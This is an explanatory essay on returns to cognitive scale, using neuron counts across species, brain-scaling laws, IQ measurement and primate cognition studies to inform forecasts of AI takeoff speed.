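# What comparative neuroscience suggests about returns to cognitive scale

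## What returns to cognitive scale are and why takeoff forecasts need them

Returns to cognitive scale are the gains in cognitive ability, or in real-world output, from increasing the amount of brain tissue or computation. Neuroscientists study them by comparing brains across species, and psychologists by comparing people. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) are also interested in them. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a modest increase in brain size made that difference, then AI systems, whose developers keep adding computing power, might go from human level to far beyond it quickly. If each addition brings a smaller gain than the one before, this will take longer.

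Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrowed k from nuclear physics to describe the dispute. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron sets free. For an AI that improves itself, k is how much further improvement each gain makes possible. If k is below one, the process dies out. The argument for that outcome is that most hard problems demand exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. If k is slightly above one, growth is steady and exponential, as in the world economy. If k is well above one, the AI turns its gains into larger, faster and better-designed minds, and improves far more quickly than human societies have. Yudkowsky favours this last view, partly because of how brains grew during human evolution. The forum essay *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* takes the opposite side and predicts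 that gains will fall away steeply around and just beyond the human frontier.

### The quantities in a takeoff forecast

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from partial to full automation of cognitive work. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) uses the automation definition, measuring the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson distinguishes this from the growth of AI's actual impact, which regulation and slow adoption can hold back.

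Forecasters usually measure the distance to cover in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted upward for better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude (OOM).

Forecasters can use comparisons between brains to estimate how wide the gap is. Davidson reasons that chimpanzees perhaps could not do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if they had evolved to do them, and that humans have about three times as many synapses. An artificial network three times larger also needs about three times the training data, so crossing the gap might take roughly ten times the computation, or one order of magnitude (OOM). His overall best guess was four OOMs, mainly because AI may master some tasks long before others, which could make the gap wide. If effective compute grows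 fivefold a year, one OOM takes about 17 months and four take nearly six years.

Models of AI that improves its own software also need an assumption about returns. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. It adds in a footnote that the AI's intelligence would also explode if it rises without limit as effective compute rises.

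Researchers have directly measured one kind of return in artificial networks. A neural scaling law is a power law relating a network's error to its size, data and training computation. Multiplying the computation by a given amount divides the reducible part of the error by a fixed factor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving this part takes roughly 90 times the training computation under the widely used "Chinchilla" law. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* observes that such a law is hard to reconcile with human differences. Human brain size naturally varies by less than a factor of two, so a law of this kind would make people nearly equal, yet their performance differs greatly on a wide range of tasks. Either something other than brain size accounts for these differences, or a small change in error can correspond to a large change in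 ability.

### From tissue to neurons, ability and results

An argument from brain size to takeoff speed depends on three links: more tissue must bring more neurons, more neurons must bring more ability, and more ability must bring better results in the world. Returns may be steep at one link and shallow at the next.

Anatomists test how brain tissue relates to neuron number by counting cells in the brains of many species. Before they had these counts, researchers relied on the encephalization quotient, an animal's actual brain size divided by the size expected for its body mass, which is about seven for humans. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) instead emphasizes the number of neurons in the cortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain. Primates have more cortical neurons for their brain size than other mammals do, so equal masses of brain can contain different amounts of computing material.

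Evidence on the link from neurons to ability comes from psychologists who give the same tasks to many species and from researchers who compare people's brain scans with their test scores. The human studies mostly concern general intelligence, or g. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and g is the common factor behind those correlations. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that g accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's scores across a varied set of tests, and that its cause is unknown. The usual estimate of g is an IQ score. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

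The evidence on the link from ability to results is partly economic, covering earnings, job performance and scientific output. In biology, the relevant result is reproduction. Yudkowsky distinguishes the cognitive return on brain size from the fitness return on cognition, citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence but had only one child. How much energy brains use and how much they grew during human evolution are evidence about all three links together, because natural selection depends on reproduction and not directly on neurons or test scores.

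### Why the verdict depends on units

Returns are increasing when each additional unit of input adds more output than the last, constant when it adds the same amount, and diminishing when it adds less. Applying these definitions requires choosing units for input and output, and changing either unit can turn increasing returns into diminishing ones, or the reverse.

Suppose that ability A depends on the number of neurons N in this way, where ln is the natural logarithm and α is a constant:

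A = α·ln N

Every doubling of N then adds the same amount of ability, about 0.69α. Each additional neuron adds roughly α/N, so returns per neuron diminish as N grows. With α set at 10, going from one billion neurons to two billion adds 6.9 points of ability, while going from 15 billion to 16 billion adds 0.6.

Now let output Y, which might be earnings or discoveries, grow by a fixed percentage with each point of ability, at a rate β:

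Y = exp(βA)

Putting the first formula into the second gives the relation between neurons and output:

Y = exp(αβ·ln N) = N^(αβ)

If αβ is 2, doubling the neurons quadruples output, and each added neuron adds more than the last. If αβ is 0.5, doubling the neurons raises output by only 41%, and each added neuron adds less. If αβ is exactly 1, output is proportional to the number of neurons. Ability rises only with the logarithm of brain size in all three cases, so we can't infer from that relationship alone that real-world output will also rise logarithmically.

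The product αβ also does not depend on the units of ability, although α and β do. Switching from IQ points to SDs divides α by 15 and multiplies β by 15. Both formulas are simplifying assumptions, and real curves may have other shapes.

Games come close to this pattern. Fogelson and colleagues review experiments with Hex and Connect Four in which a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing skill, rose with the logarithm of its training computation. But Elo is itself the logarithm of another quantity, Bradley–Terry strength, defined so that a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. In the same experiments, therefore, strength grew as a power law of computation, while the win rate against a fixed opponent flattened towards 100%. In chess, any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so more computation barely improves an engine's results against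 humans, though engines can go on improving against one another. Where only rank counts, as when a contract goes to the best performer, someone with a tiny lead can win the whole reward.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out a similar case for tasks with many steps. Assume that a language model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that it never corrects an error. The length of task that it completes with probability s is then:

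H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps without error. At 99% accuracy, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693. Accuracy rises by nine percentage points the first time and only 0.9 the second, but the task length grows about tenfold each time.

Their experiments support the general point but not the exact formula. Models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so p is not constant, as the formula assumes. The drop occurred partly because a model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely.

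### IQ has no natural unit

IQ scores are based on rank. Test publishers convert raw scores so that the population forms a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. A score of 130 puts a person in the top 2%, but Haier (2014) explains in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that it does not make that person 30% smarter than someone with 100. He adds that a three-point gain means something different for a person who starts at 100 than for one who starts at 133. Haier nevertheless calls IQ an interval scale, a term that normally implies equal steps without a true zero, as with degrees Celsius. His example better fits the stricter view of Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), who treat the scores in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* as at best ordinal, meaning that they give only an order.

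The distinction matters because we can't tell whether returns are rising or falling unless the steps on the ability scale are equal. A straight line on a plot of IQ against brain volume shows constant returns only if ten IQ points represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Stretching the upper part of the scale would bend the line upward, and compressing it would bend the line downward, without changing how the people tested rank.

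Forecasts depend heavily on the scale used to measure ability. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a profession of two million people. Moving from the median to one standard deviation above it takes someone from rank 1,000,000 to about 300,000, while moving from three standard deviations to four takes them from about 2,700 to 63. The essay then supposes that effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude, and converts each order of magnitude into either a 20-fold improvement in rank or a gain of 1.2 standard deviations. The second conversion puts AI much further beyond the best humans.

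Item response theory is a partial alternative to ranking. It places people and questions on one scale, based on the chance that a person of a given ability answers each question correctly. The forum essay *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* uses this approach to argue that IQ is roughly logarithmic in effective compute, with a very rough guess of 50 IQ points per OOM. The essay notes that AI success rates on a test follow a symmetrical S-shaped curve when plotted against OOMs. A commenter replies, persuasively, that the shape comes from test design, since developers do not release tests that current systems already pass and they set the difficulty so that scores will not reach the ceiling too soon. A symmetrical curve is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis, but it does not show what an extra IQ point is worth in practice.

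### Four ways of adding cognition

Someone who wants more thinking done can add more minds, run minds faster, build larger minds or design better ones. AI developers can do all of these, and one improvement may allow several at once. Redwood Research guesses that ten times as much effective compute could allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations more able.

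The four are poor substitutes for one another. Garry Kasparov once won a chess match against the World, a large public that voted on its moves. Yudkowsky cites the match when he discusses how inefficiently human groups combine their thinking. Davidson likewise expects that doubling the research talent working on AI would less than double the rate of progress, because people duplicate effort and some work has to happen in sequence.

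Evidence from brains is mainly about the effects of making minds larger, and even there, differences in size are mixed with differences in design. Yudkowsky thinks most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic, meaning that they lie in how the brain processes information. If so, the gap between the two species overstates what size alone would add. Humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and share knowledge through language, so part of their success comes from many minds working together.

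The correlation between brain size and ability may also differ from the effect of making a brain larger. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ among people at about 0.3, but notes that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could explain part of it. If good nutrition enlarges the brain and separately raises test scores, then extra brain tissue would add less than the correlation suggests. Haier makes a related point about g, that correlational studies have produced strong findings but the scores they rely on are not sufficient for experiments that try to raise intelligence. A developer who trains the same network design at three times the size on the same data changes only size, a control that comparisons between people or between species lack.

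## Brain mass and neuron number across species

Anatomists can't tell from a brain's weight alone how many neurons it contains. The cerebral cortex of a young giraffe weighs about 390 grams, close to the weight of a gorilla's, but *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) reports 1.7 billion cortical neurons for the giraffe and an estimated 8.9 billion for the gorilla. Cell counts have shown that the relationship between brain size and neuron number differs between groups of mammals. For much of the twentieth century, researchers had assumed that one rule applied to all mammals.

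### How anatomists count neurons

Nobody can count billions of cells one by one, and early estimates were little more than guesses. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reports that estimates for the human brain ranged from 3 billion neurons in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981. Researchers then settled on 100 billion around 1991, without any clear measurement to support it.

In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator, which produced most of the figures below. The researcher cuts a preserved brain into parts, weighs them and grinds each one in detergent. This breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and nearly every brain cell has exactly one nucleus. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly, hence "isotropic". The researcher stains the DNA so that the nuclei glow, counts them in a few tiny samples under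 a microscope, and scales the count up to the full volume. To find how many cells were neurons, the researcher uses an antibody that marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. If a litre of liquid holds 2 million nuclei per millilitre, the tissue contained 2 billion cells. If 10% of the nuclei carry NeuN, 200 million were neurons.

The method misses any neurons that lack NeuN. It also destroys the shapes of the cells and their positions within each piece of tissue.

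Stereology, the older approach, estimates the number of neurons by sampling intact tissue. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) applied it to ten long-finned pilot whales. The researchers cut one hemisphere from each animal into slabs a centimetre thick and laid a grid of points over the slabs to estimate the volume of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. They then took small bars of tissue at regular intervals, cut a thin section from each bar and counted the neurons inside tiny boxes of known size. Multiplying neuron density by volume gave an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice the stereological figure for humans. They counted about 198 neurons per whale, so each counted neuron represented roughly 190 million in the estimate.

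### The dispute over whales

The isotropic fractionator gives far lower numbers for whales. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, divided the cortex of one hemisphere into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where an earlier stereological study of the same species had found 12.8 billion. Their count was close to the 3.4 billion they expected for a non-primate cortex of that mass. A similar calculation from cortical mass gives a short-finned pilot whale about 3 billion, less than a tenth of what Mortensen and colleagues found in the long-finned pilot whale.

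Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the stereologists sampled too little tissue. The earlier minke study examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Many of its counting frames were so small that they probably contained no neurons.

But sparse sampling does not fully explain the gap. A count of 200 cells has a random error of about 7% (one divided by the square root of 200), and Mortensen and colleagues estimated theirs at 8%. Uneven density across the cortex could make the error larger, but random sampling should produce errors in both directions. The stereological counts for minke whales, harbour porpoises and pilot whales are all several times higher than the fractionator results or predictions, so a bias in one of the methods seems more likely than random error.

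The lower figure is still more likely. Other researchers have compared the two methods on other brain tissue, and with adequate sampling the results agreed. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also point out that both methods give similar numbers of non-neuronal cells in the minke cortex, so the fractionator does not seem to lose cells. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because if the antibody had failed to mark 9.6 billion neurons, they would have been counted among the 133 billion non-neuronal cells and raised that total by only about 7%. However, the antibody marked 54 billion neurons in the same animal's cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, which is evidence against such a failure. The count comes from a single whale, but the team preserved its other hemisphere, and a thorough stereological count of it could test the result directly.

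If pilot whales have 37 billion cortical neurons, then Mortensen and colleagues are right that the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain why humans are more capable. If they have 3 billion, they fall between monkeys and great apes, and humans have more cortical neurons than any other species counted so far.

### What a tenfold rise in neurons costs in tissue

Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators describe each group of mammals with a power law that links brain mass M to the number of neurons N:

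M = a·N^b

If the scaling exponent b is 1, mass rises in proportion to the number of neurons, N. If b is above 1, the average tissue per neuron grows as N^(b−1), and each added neuron requires more tissue than the last. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give an exponent of 1.130 for primates. Kazu and colleagues found 1.373 across five even-toed ungulates, the group that includes pigs, antelopes and giraffes, and 1.456 for rodents and rabbits pooled with afrotherians, the group that includes elephants.

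| Group | Exponent b | Brain mass when neurons rise tenfold | Tissue per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 1.130 | 13.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Even-toed ungulates | 1.373 | 23.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Rodents, rabbits and afrotherians | 1.456 | 28.6 times | 2.9 times |

If a 10-gram brain had ten times as many neurons, it would weigh 135 grams under the primate rule, 236 grams under the ungulate rule and 286 grams under the rodent rule. With a hundred times as many, it would weigh about 1.8, 5.6 and 8.2 kilograms. Conversely, a brain with ten times the mass would have 7.7 times the neurons under the primate rule and 4.9 times under the rodent rule. Adding brain mass therefore brings diminishing returns in neurons in all three groups, but only slightly in primates.

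The difference between the rodent and ungulate exponents is too small to rely on. The standard errors are about 0.09 and 0.12, and one of the five ungulates was a juvenile giraffe whose brain had not finished growing. With more species, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report a single exponent of 1.291 for non-primates.

The gap between primates and other mammals is much better established, and it is widest in the cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species and found that cortical mass scales with the number of cortical neurons raised to the power of 1.087 in primates and 1.688 in other mammals. Ten times the cortical neurons therefore takes 12 times the cortical tissue in a primate and 49 times in another mammal. Even on the shallower non-primate curve that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fitted later, a cortex with 16 billion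 neurons, the usual estimate for humans, would weigh nearly 20 kilograms, whereas the human cortex weighs about 1.2 kilograms. No land mammal has a cortex anywhere near 20 kilograms, so this estimate extends the curve far beyond its data, but it gives an idea of how much less tissue primates need for the same number of neurons.

Primates need less brain tissue for a given number of neurons because their neurons stay small. The density of non-neuronal cells hardly varies between species, so when a milligram of brain contains fewer neurons, those neurons must be larger, counting their branches as well as their cell bodies. In most mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger ones, but neuron size increases much less among primates. The smallest primates pack cortical neurons about as densely as other mammals with a cortex of similar size, and the difference appears in species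 with larger brains.

Monkeys have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents or ungulates with a similar mass of cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas argue that the primary visual cortex, which is unusually dense in primates, does not account for the whole difference. That area holds about a third of the cortical neurons in non-human primates, so it could explain a surplus of only around 30%.

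### Neuron counts for individual species

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. It is the average of four male brains, and Goriely calculates that, with so small a sample, the true average for men could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025) replied to the criticism in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stands by the original figure.

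Estimates of neuron number in the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others.

The elephant shows why researchers count cortical neurons separately. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The paper suggests that the extra cerebellar neurons serve movement and sensation, perhaps including control of the trunk.

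The comparison also includes two much smaller brains, those of the mouse and the macaw. Herculano-Houzel, Mota and Lent counted neurons in the mouse brain in 2006, and Olkowicz and colleagues counted them in parrots and songbirds in 2016. Birds lack a layered cortex, so the macaw figure is for the pallium, the corresponding part of its forebrain. The totals for the chimpanzee and gorilla come from applying the primate formula to their brain masses.

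| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Cortical neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,460 g | 86 billion (four men), 67 billion (five women) | 16 billion | Goriely; Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | about 28 billion (calculated) | 6–7 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Gorilla | 574 g | about 34 billion (calculated) | 8.9 billion (estimated) | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues; Kazu and colleagues |
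| African elephant | 4,420 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues; Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | no count | 37.2 billion (stereology) | Mortensen and colleagues |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 g | no count | 3.0 billion (predicted) | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
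| Orca | 6,052 g | no count | 4.7 billion (predicted) | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion (pallium) | Olkowicz and colleagues |
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 14 million | Herculano-Houzel, Mota and Lent |

Humans have far more cortical neurons than elephants or orcas, though their brains are smaller. Judging returns to scale by brain mass in these species would therefore suggest that a larger brain adds very little. A macaw's 21-gram brain is comparable by neuron count to the 93-gram brain of a rhesus monkey, which has 1.7 billion cortical neurons.

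### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013), in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, summarize an influential claim of Herculano-Houzel's. In its neuron numbers, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, and human cognitive abilities might simply reflect having the most neurons. The elephant count, published a year later, ruled this out for neurons in the whole brain, so the claim now has to be about the cortex. It depends on four premises:

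1. A human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its mass should have.
2. Those neurons divide between the cortex and the cerebellum in the usual proportion.
3. A human neuron can do about as much as a neuron in another primate.
4. Cognitive ability depends mainly on the number of cortical neurons.

If all four premises are true, a chimpanzee brain that grew to human size along the primate curve would have roughly human abilities, and the difference between the two species would be good evidence about returns to scale. Only cognitive tests can settle whether ability follows neuron number, but anatomy and cell physiology provide evidence about the other premises.

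The total number of neurons in the human brain fits the primate formula well. For the four male brains, which averaged 1,509 grams, the formula predicts about 81 billion neurons, and the count was 86 billion. For the five female brains, which averaged 1,291 grams, it predicts about 70 billion, and the count was 67 billion. Brain size may therefore partly explain why the two human studies disagree, although Goriely found no clear relation between mass and neuron number among the women. The test is somewhat circular, because the formula was derived from data that include the four men.

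The human cortex fits the primate scaling rule less well. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate that a primate brain of 1,460 grams should have 24.5 billion cortical neurons, but humans have about 16 billion. An unusual surplus of cortical neurons therefore can't be what sets people apart. Humans have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, which is close to the mammalian average, while the elephant has 45.

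Some researchers object that humans are outliers among primates. A 2019 study by Miller and colleagues, which included fossils and accounted for how species are related, found that the relation between brain and body size shifted when the human lineage split from other apes, and again later in human evolution. Human brains are therefore exceptionally large for a primate's body, but the study also found that the human neocortex is not exceptionally large compared with the rest of the brain. These findings raise the question of why human brains grew so much. They do not show that the extra tissue is of a different kind, so size could still be the cause of human ability.

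### Do human neurons differ from those of other species?

The premise that neurons are interchangeable is the weakest of the four, and it looks doubtful for whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites than a giraffe's. Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives signals, so the whale's neurons can probably take in and combine less information. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about a third in even-toed ungulates. Even if the whale has as many cortical neurons as a baboon, it may get less computation from them.

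Some human-specific genes affect how many neurons form, and others affect the neurons themselves. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL increase the supply of the cells that produce cortical neurons, which partly explains how the human brain became large. When researchers add SRGAP2C to mice, connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous. If the second kind of gene made a large difference to ability, that would support Yudkowsky's view that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is mostly algorithmic.

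Human cortical neurons look different from those of other species. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* cites a comparison of the prefrontal cortex in humans, macaques and marmosets, in which the human dendrites were larger and had more branch points. It reports similar observations from a comparison with chimpanzees. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of one common type of cortical neuron total 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. Some of this may be a side effect of size, because the human cortex is about twice as thick as a mouse's and these neurons have to reach its surface. If a bigger cortex brings more elaborate neurons with it, the extra complexity is part of the return to scale rather than an alternative to it.

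Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a neuron, are harder to explain in this way. In 2021 Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues measured the conductance of two kinds of channel, meaning how readily current passes through them, in the cortical neurons of ten mammals. In nine of them, including marmosets and macaques, larger neurons had more conductance, by an amount that kept the total per unit of brain volume about the same. Human neurons had much less than this rule predicts. Humans therefore depart from the pattern in the other primates measured, but the sample included no other apes, so the change may have come before the split from chimpanzees. The recordings also don't show that lower conductance makes anyone smarter. It may save energy for other uses, which would have made a large brain easier to supply with energy, and the abilities could still come from the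 brain's size.

The most direct attempt to measure what a single neuron can do is a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues at the Hebrew University and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They built detailed computer models of neurons, fed them simulated signals, and trained a small artificial network to predict when each one would fire. The harder a neuron was to imitate, the more complex they took it to be. The data page for the study, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists 24 neuron models and gives the formula for the resulting score, the Functional Complexity Index:

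FCI = log₁₀(1000·(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000·(1 − 0.9))

AUC measures how well the network distinguishes moments when the neuron fires from those when it does not. Perfect prediction gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.99 corresponds to an index of 0.5, and an AUC of 0.9 to an index of 1.

Human neurons scored higher than rat neurons. Wang and Pang (2026), in *新研究：人类智力奥秘或藏于单个脑细胞中*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, say that the researchers credit the more complex dendrites and distinctive electrical properties of human cells. The report presents the finding as a challenge to the view that intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and connections. The experiment doesn't show that much, because the team set out to compare human neurons with those of rats, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. Chimpanzee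 neurons might score as high as human ones, and then complexity would explain none of the cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees. In addition, the index measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, not how much useful work it does.

But if a human neuron could do twice as much as a chimpanzee's, humans would have about five times the capacity, since they have about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons. The number of neurons would then explain only a factor of 2.5.

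How neurons connect may also matter. *Of mice and men* describes computer reconstructions of the upper layers of human and mouse cortex. The human networks were more complex, even though human neurons are much less densely packed. Neither the number nor the size of the neurons could explain this difference. The human cells had denser dendrites close to the cell body, which changed how they connected. Like the comparison with rats, this one doesn't show how much of the difference is specific to humans rather than shared with other apes.

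Wack (2026) departs furthest from the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *Beyond scaling*, a perspective article, proposes four levels of vertebrate intelligence: rodent, primate, human and cetacean. Each level has its own architecture for sending feedback signals through the brain, and Wack argues that moving between levels takes reorganization, not just more tissue. He interprets the low channel density of human neurons as part of this reorganization, because it frees energy for long-distance connections. If he is right, a chimpanzee brain that grew to human size without rewiring would still fall well short of human ability. The article organizes existing findings and does not report an experiment that separates size from organization. The separate level for cetaceans is also open to question, since Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues see no solid behavioural evidence that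 whales and dolphins match even the great apes.

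## Brain size and performance on cognitive tests across species

Among primates, species with larger brains usually do better on cognitive tests. Results for other animals are mixed, and researchers disagree about what the tests measure, even in primates.

### What a fair comparison requires

An animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to ability. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which New World monkeys had to remember which box held food. The monkeys did much better with nine boxes than with two, although nine should be harder. With two boxes, a guess is right half the time, so the monkeys apparently didn't bother to pay attention.

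An animal's body and senses also affect how well it does on cognitive tests. A common test of self-control uses a transparent cylinder, open at both ends, with food in the middle. The animal passes if it goes round to an opening and fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats did as well as apes and members of the crow family, and that the size of the apparatus affected the result. A researcher quoted in Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* points out that raccoons, which have a reputation as clever problem-solvers, are also very dexterous.

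Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well on many cognitive tests, but they inherited much of both traits from a common ancestor. Counting them as four independent data points therefore overstates the evidence that brain size and performance are linked. Researchers correct for this with phylogenetic regression, which models close relatives as deviating from the general trend in similar ways, so the four apes count for less than four distantly related species would.

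### Studies of primates

*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) pooled earlier experiments on primates. According to Discover's *What Are the Smartest Primates?*, the experiments covered 24 genera and nine types of task, such as mazes and tangles of patterned strings. Very few genera did well on one task and particularly badly on another. The team therefore estimated a single general ability for each genus, with great apes ranking highest and lemurs lowest.

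In 2007, Deaner, van Schaik and two colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted these scores. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted the scores well, while measures that corrected for body size did not. Deaner warned against taking this too literally, because elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

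A later study, *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023), used behaviour in the wild instead of laboratory tests. From a review of more than 4,000 publications, the researchers took counts of how often observers had reported tool use, extracting hidden food, innovation, social learning and deception in 68 primate species. They adjusted the counts for how much scientists had studied each species and averaged them into a score called "Big G", the species-level counterpart of g. They then used phylogenetic regression to see which measures predicted Big G. A standardized coefficient of 0.5 means that a species one standard deviation above average on a measure tends to score half a standard deviation higher on Big G.

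| Predictor of Big G | Standardized coefficient | p-value | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex volume | 0.675 | below 0.0001 | 40 |
| Brain volume | 0.553 | below 0.0001 | 68 |
| Logarithm of neocortex volume | 0.501 | 0.0008 | 40 |
| Logarithm of brain volume | 0.442 | 0.0001 | 68 |
| Logarithm of body mass | 0.378 | 0.0014 | 68 |
| Encephalization quotient | 0.257 | 0.051 | 68 |
| Brain mass relative to body mass | 0.227 | 0.134 | 61 |
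| Neocortex ratio | 0.225 | 0.172 | 40 |

The results agree with Deaner's on absolute size, even though the two teams measured ability in completely different ways. The ability scores themselves agree less closely. An earlier version of Big G correlated with the laboratory scores at 0.48, so each accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The trend also has large exceptions. The western gorilla, with a brain of about 490 cubic centimetres, has a Big G score close to the average, while the tufted capuchin, a monkey with a brain of 67 cubic centimetres, scores higher.

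The study also lists a score for humans, about 5.1 standard deviations above the average. The researchers calculated this score from human brain volume, using the trend in other primates, instead of measuring it, so it can't serve as evidence that human abilities follow from human brain size. The same method puts Neanderthals slightly above modern humans.

van Schaik and colleagues examined a more uniform experiment. A collaboration called ManyPrimates had tested 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. ManyPrimates found that none of 11 features of the species' ecology and social life, including diet, group size and home range, predicted performance. van Schaik and colleagues found that brain mass did, though only just in the full sample. The slope was 0.111 for each unit of the natural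 logarithm of brain mass. When they kept only the 11 species with at least ten tested animals, the slope hardly changed, at 0.114, but the fit became almost perfect. Much of the scatter in the full sample therefore probably came from testing too few individuals. A slope of 0.114 means that doubling brain mass adds about eight percentage points to the share of correct choices.

But the test may not have measured memory. Larger-brained species were already ahead at a delay of zero seconds, and performance fell at about the same rate in all species as the delay grew. If larger brains helped animals remember, their advantage should have increased with the delay. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that larger-brained animals were better at directing their attention. Smaller-brained animals may also have taken longer to choose, which would have made their real delays longer.

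Other comparisons have found no advantage for large brains. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* cites mouse lemurs, which matched monkeys on a primate intelligence test even though their brains are a tiny fraction of the size.

### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known comparison beyond primates, with 567 animals from 36 species. They used the cylinder task and a second task, A-not-B, in which an experimenter repeatedly hides food in one place and then moves it to another while the animal watches. The animal fails if it searches the old place. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly. Great apes scored highest on the cylinder task.

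Later results fit the brain-size explanation less well. Most of the 36 species were mammals, and later studies tested more birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that all three birds did as well as apes on the cylinder task. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a good result for a songbird with an even smaller brain. Parrots can wait a long time for a better reward, yet they did less well than crows on the cylinder task, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the task is a poor measure. A single ability seems unlikely to explain all these results.

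One objection is that the task is too simple. Psychologists usually use "self-control" to mean giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is harder than avoiding bumping into a plastic wall. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, the psychologist Michael Beran praises the size of MacLean's database but argues that it doesn't show how self-control evolved.

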